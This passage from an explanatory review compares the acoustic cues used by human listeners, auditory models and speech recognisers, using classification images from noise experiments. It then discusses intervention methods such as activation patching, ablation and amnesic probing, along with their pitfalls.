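where $N_j$ is the energy of the noise in region $j$, a short stretch of time in a narrow band of frequencies. The term $s_k$ allows for which word was really there, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. The weights $\beta_j$, plotted by time and frequency, are the classification image. They are cue weights of the kind introduced in the first section, except that the experimenter doesn't have to choose the cues in advance. In a simpler version, the experimenter averages the noise from all trials with one answer and subtracts the average from trials with the other. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies this calculation to image networks.

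Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, tested three French listeners, two of them co-authors, on 10,000 trials each. They divided the sound into 1,380 regions and estimated a weight for each. With so many weights, an ordinary regression would mostly fit chance patterns, so they favoured images that changed smoothly from one region to the next. They chose the amount of smoothing that best predicted answers not used to fit the regression.

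The largest weights were on the second formant, where it moves between the vowels and the consonant. Noise near 2,000 hertz at that moment made listeners more likely to hear /d/, and noise near 1,500 hertz made them more likely to hear /b/. This agrees with the 1950s experiments on synthetic speech, but those varied only the cue the experimenters suspected.

Listeners also gave weight to the end of the first vowel, although it carried no information about the consonant because both words used the same recording of that vowel. Varnet and colleagues suggest that listeners judge the second formant relative to its height in the preceding syllable, which is another form of compensation. No analysis of the recordings alone could have shown that listeners relied on this uninformative part of the signal.

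The researchers then gave the task to a program that compares the sound with the difference between the two words, region by region. This is the best strategy for an observer that can only add up evidence. The program depended mainly on the start of the first formant, where the words differ most in energy, and its classification image was very different from the listeners'. Predicting that people would use the most useful cue in the recordings would therefore have been wrong.

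### Auditory models as artificial listeners

*Consonant-in-noise discrimination using an auditory model with different speech-based decision devices* (Osses Vecchi and Varnet, 2021) replaced the simple program with a model of human hearing. The model imitates the processing of sound from the outer ear to the midbrain, then compares the result with stored templates of the two words. Of two new human listeners, one relied mostly on the end of the first vowel and the other on the start of the second. The model used only the start of the second vowel, whichever of two decision rules it used. Its image also suggested that it depended more on formant timing, whereas both listeners depended more on formant frequency.

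Osses and Varnet (2024), in *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations*, repeated the comparison with 12 listeners. Each listener completed 4,000 trials in each of three kinds of noise, and the model was tested on the same noises. The procedure made the speech quieter after a correct answer and louder after a mistake, in steps that hold any observer's accuracy at about 71%. The model and the listeners therefore had matching accuracy by design, and any difference in cues had to show up in other measures.

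The researchers measured how well the noise alone predicted each answer. In the table, 0% means the prediction was no better than one that ignored the noise, and 100% means it was perfect.

| Noise | Listeners (average) | Auditory model (average) |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 8.1% | 36.0% |
| White noise with added bursts of energy | 13.3% | 37.6% |
| Noise with stronger slow fluctuations | 11.8% | 43.4% |

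A value of 8.1% corresponds to predicting about 54% of the answers correctly. The noise influences each trial only slightly, so the method needs thousands of trials.

Both the listeners and the model gave large weights to the first two formants at the start of the second syllable. The model's images had weight in many more regions, and Osses and Varnet conclude that it relied on more cues than people did. This is plausible, but the model was also more consistent, and consistency makes weak weights easier to detect. The regression sets weights to zero unless they improve its predictions enough. In white noise, it returned empty images for two of the 12 listeners, who must have been using some cue, since they were right on about 71% of trials. People may therefore also use some of the model's extra cues, but too erratically for the regression to find.

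Listeners differed from one another more than the researchers had expected. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that listeners' images would be similar enough for one listener's image to predict another's answers. In the noise with added bursts, every listener's image predicted that listener's own answers better than chance, but only 67 of the 132 predictions from one listener to another succeeded. Most images included the second formant, but the weights on secondary cues varied. Native language, age and hearing did not explain the differences. A comparison with the average image would have hidden these differences.

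Like the simpler regressions in earlier sections, this one can miss a rule that depends on a combination of cues. The experiment also used only one recording of each of the two words, so observers may have learned peculiarities of those recordings.

### Could a speech recogniser take the same test?

*FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) describes software that runs the same experiment on people or auditory models and analyses both sets of answers identically. An auditory model with two templates is much simpler than a speech recogniser, but the experiment could in principle also be run on a recogniser restricted to two answers.

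Tuttösí and colleagues came close to this comparison in their study of speech timing. They randomly changed the speed and pitch of 13 successive stretches of a sentence, instead of adding noise. The sentence ended in a word halfway between "peel" and "pill". They used 250 answers per listener to calculate how the speed at each moment affected the vowel people heard. Native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese showed nearly the same pattern.

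They did not run this experiment on Whisper, which transcribed only the finished sentences with their fixed patterns of slowing. It would have been easy, because they had already used the probabilities Whisper gave to the two words to find an ambiguous vowel. Analysing those probabilities for the randomly altered sentences would show when Whisper is sensitive to speed, and in which direction.

Speed clearly affected the native English speakers in this test, although it hardly affected them when the vowel was clear. This kind of test has to make the main cue unreliable, because otherwise no answers would change, so its results may not apply to clear speech. The researchers also scaled each listener's pattern to a standard size, which preserves its shape but removes information about how strong the effect was.

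Researchers can also use the natural variation between recordings to see which cues correlate with people's and models' answers. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) did this for sound symbolism, the tendency for some words to sound rounder or sharper than others. The ratings of the best of eight speech models, Qwen3-Omni, correlated with people's at 0.470, where the reliability of people's ratings allowed a maximum of 0.843. The cue most closely related to people's judgments was spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies, with a correlation of 0.431. No model's ratings correlated with any cue above 0.104. This is good evidence that the models' ratings don't follow spectral tilt, but weaker evidence that people rely on it, because natural recordings that differ in tilt also differ in other ways.

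### Changing the activity inside a model

The most direct internal test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change the feature and measure the effect on the answer. In the layer that stores voice onset time and pitch separately, replacing the pitch value leaves $3V + 0F$ unchanged, so the answer doesn't depend on pitch.

One version, activation patching, moves activity from one input to another. To test a recogniser's use of pitch for "beer" and "pier", a researcher could:

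1. Make two syllables that differ only in onset pitch, and record the log-odds of "pier" for each.
2. Save the activity of one part of the model while it processes the high-pitched syllable.
3. Play the low-pitched syllable, but replace the activity of that part with the saved activity.
4. Compare the change in log-odds with the change that the pitch itself produced.

If raising the pitch increases the log-odds from 0.2 to 1.7, and patching alone increases them from 0.2 to 1.4, the patched part can produce 80% of pitch's effect. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used patching on speech recognisers and traced repetition errors to particular interactions between the part that processes sound and the part that writes text.

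Researchers can also switch off parts of a network and measure how its accuracy changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with a network that classifies scenes in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020). Without the 20 units that mattered most for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all types of scene fell by only about two points, so the damage was specific. Some of the important units responded to snow, which suggests that the network used snow as a cue. However, those units might respond to any smooth white surface, and only controlled pictures could tell the difference.

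In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) combined probing with removal. They removed the information that linear probes used to recover grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the language model BERT. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. How well a probe could recover a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

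An intervention can fail to show that a model relies on a cue if the model has a backup. Suppose two units both carry the pitch and the next layer uses whichever is more active. Removing either unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model ignores pitch. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a language model. When they removed a single layer, later layers often changed their output in ways that partly compensated.

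Accuracy may also fall after a cue is removed even if the model doesn't use that cue. Setting a unit to zero may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and that alone may lower accuracy. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with the removal of the same amount of randomly chosen activity. When cues are redundant, a direction that a probe uses to read pitch may also partly encode voice onset time, so removing it would affect both.

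Finding the right part to change is itself difficult. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, to compare methods of locating the variables that language models use. On this benchmark, sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activity into separately meaningful features, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

Editing the recording or picture avoids several of these problems. Raising the pitch of a syllable affects every pathway in the model, including the backups, and researchers can play the same file to a person. If editing the pitch changes a recogniser's answers but removing a supposed pitch unit does not, the recogniser relies on pitch, and the researchers have not found everywhere it does so.
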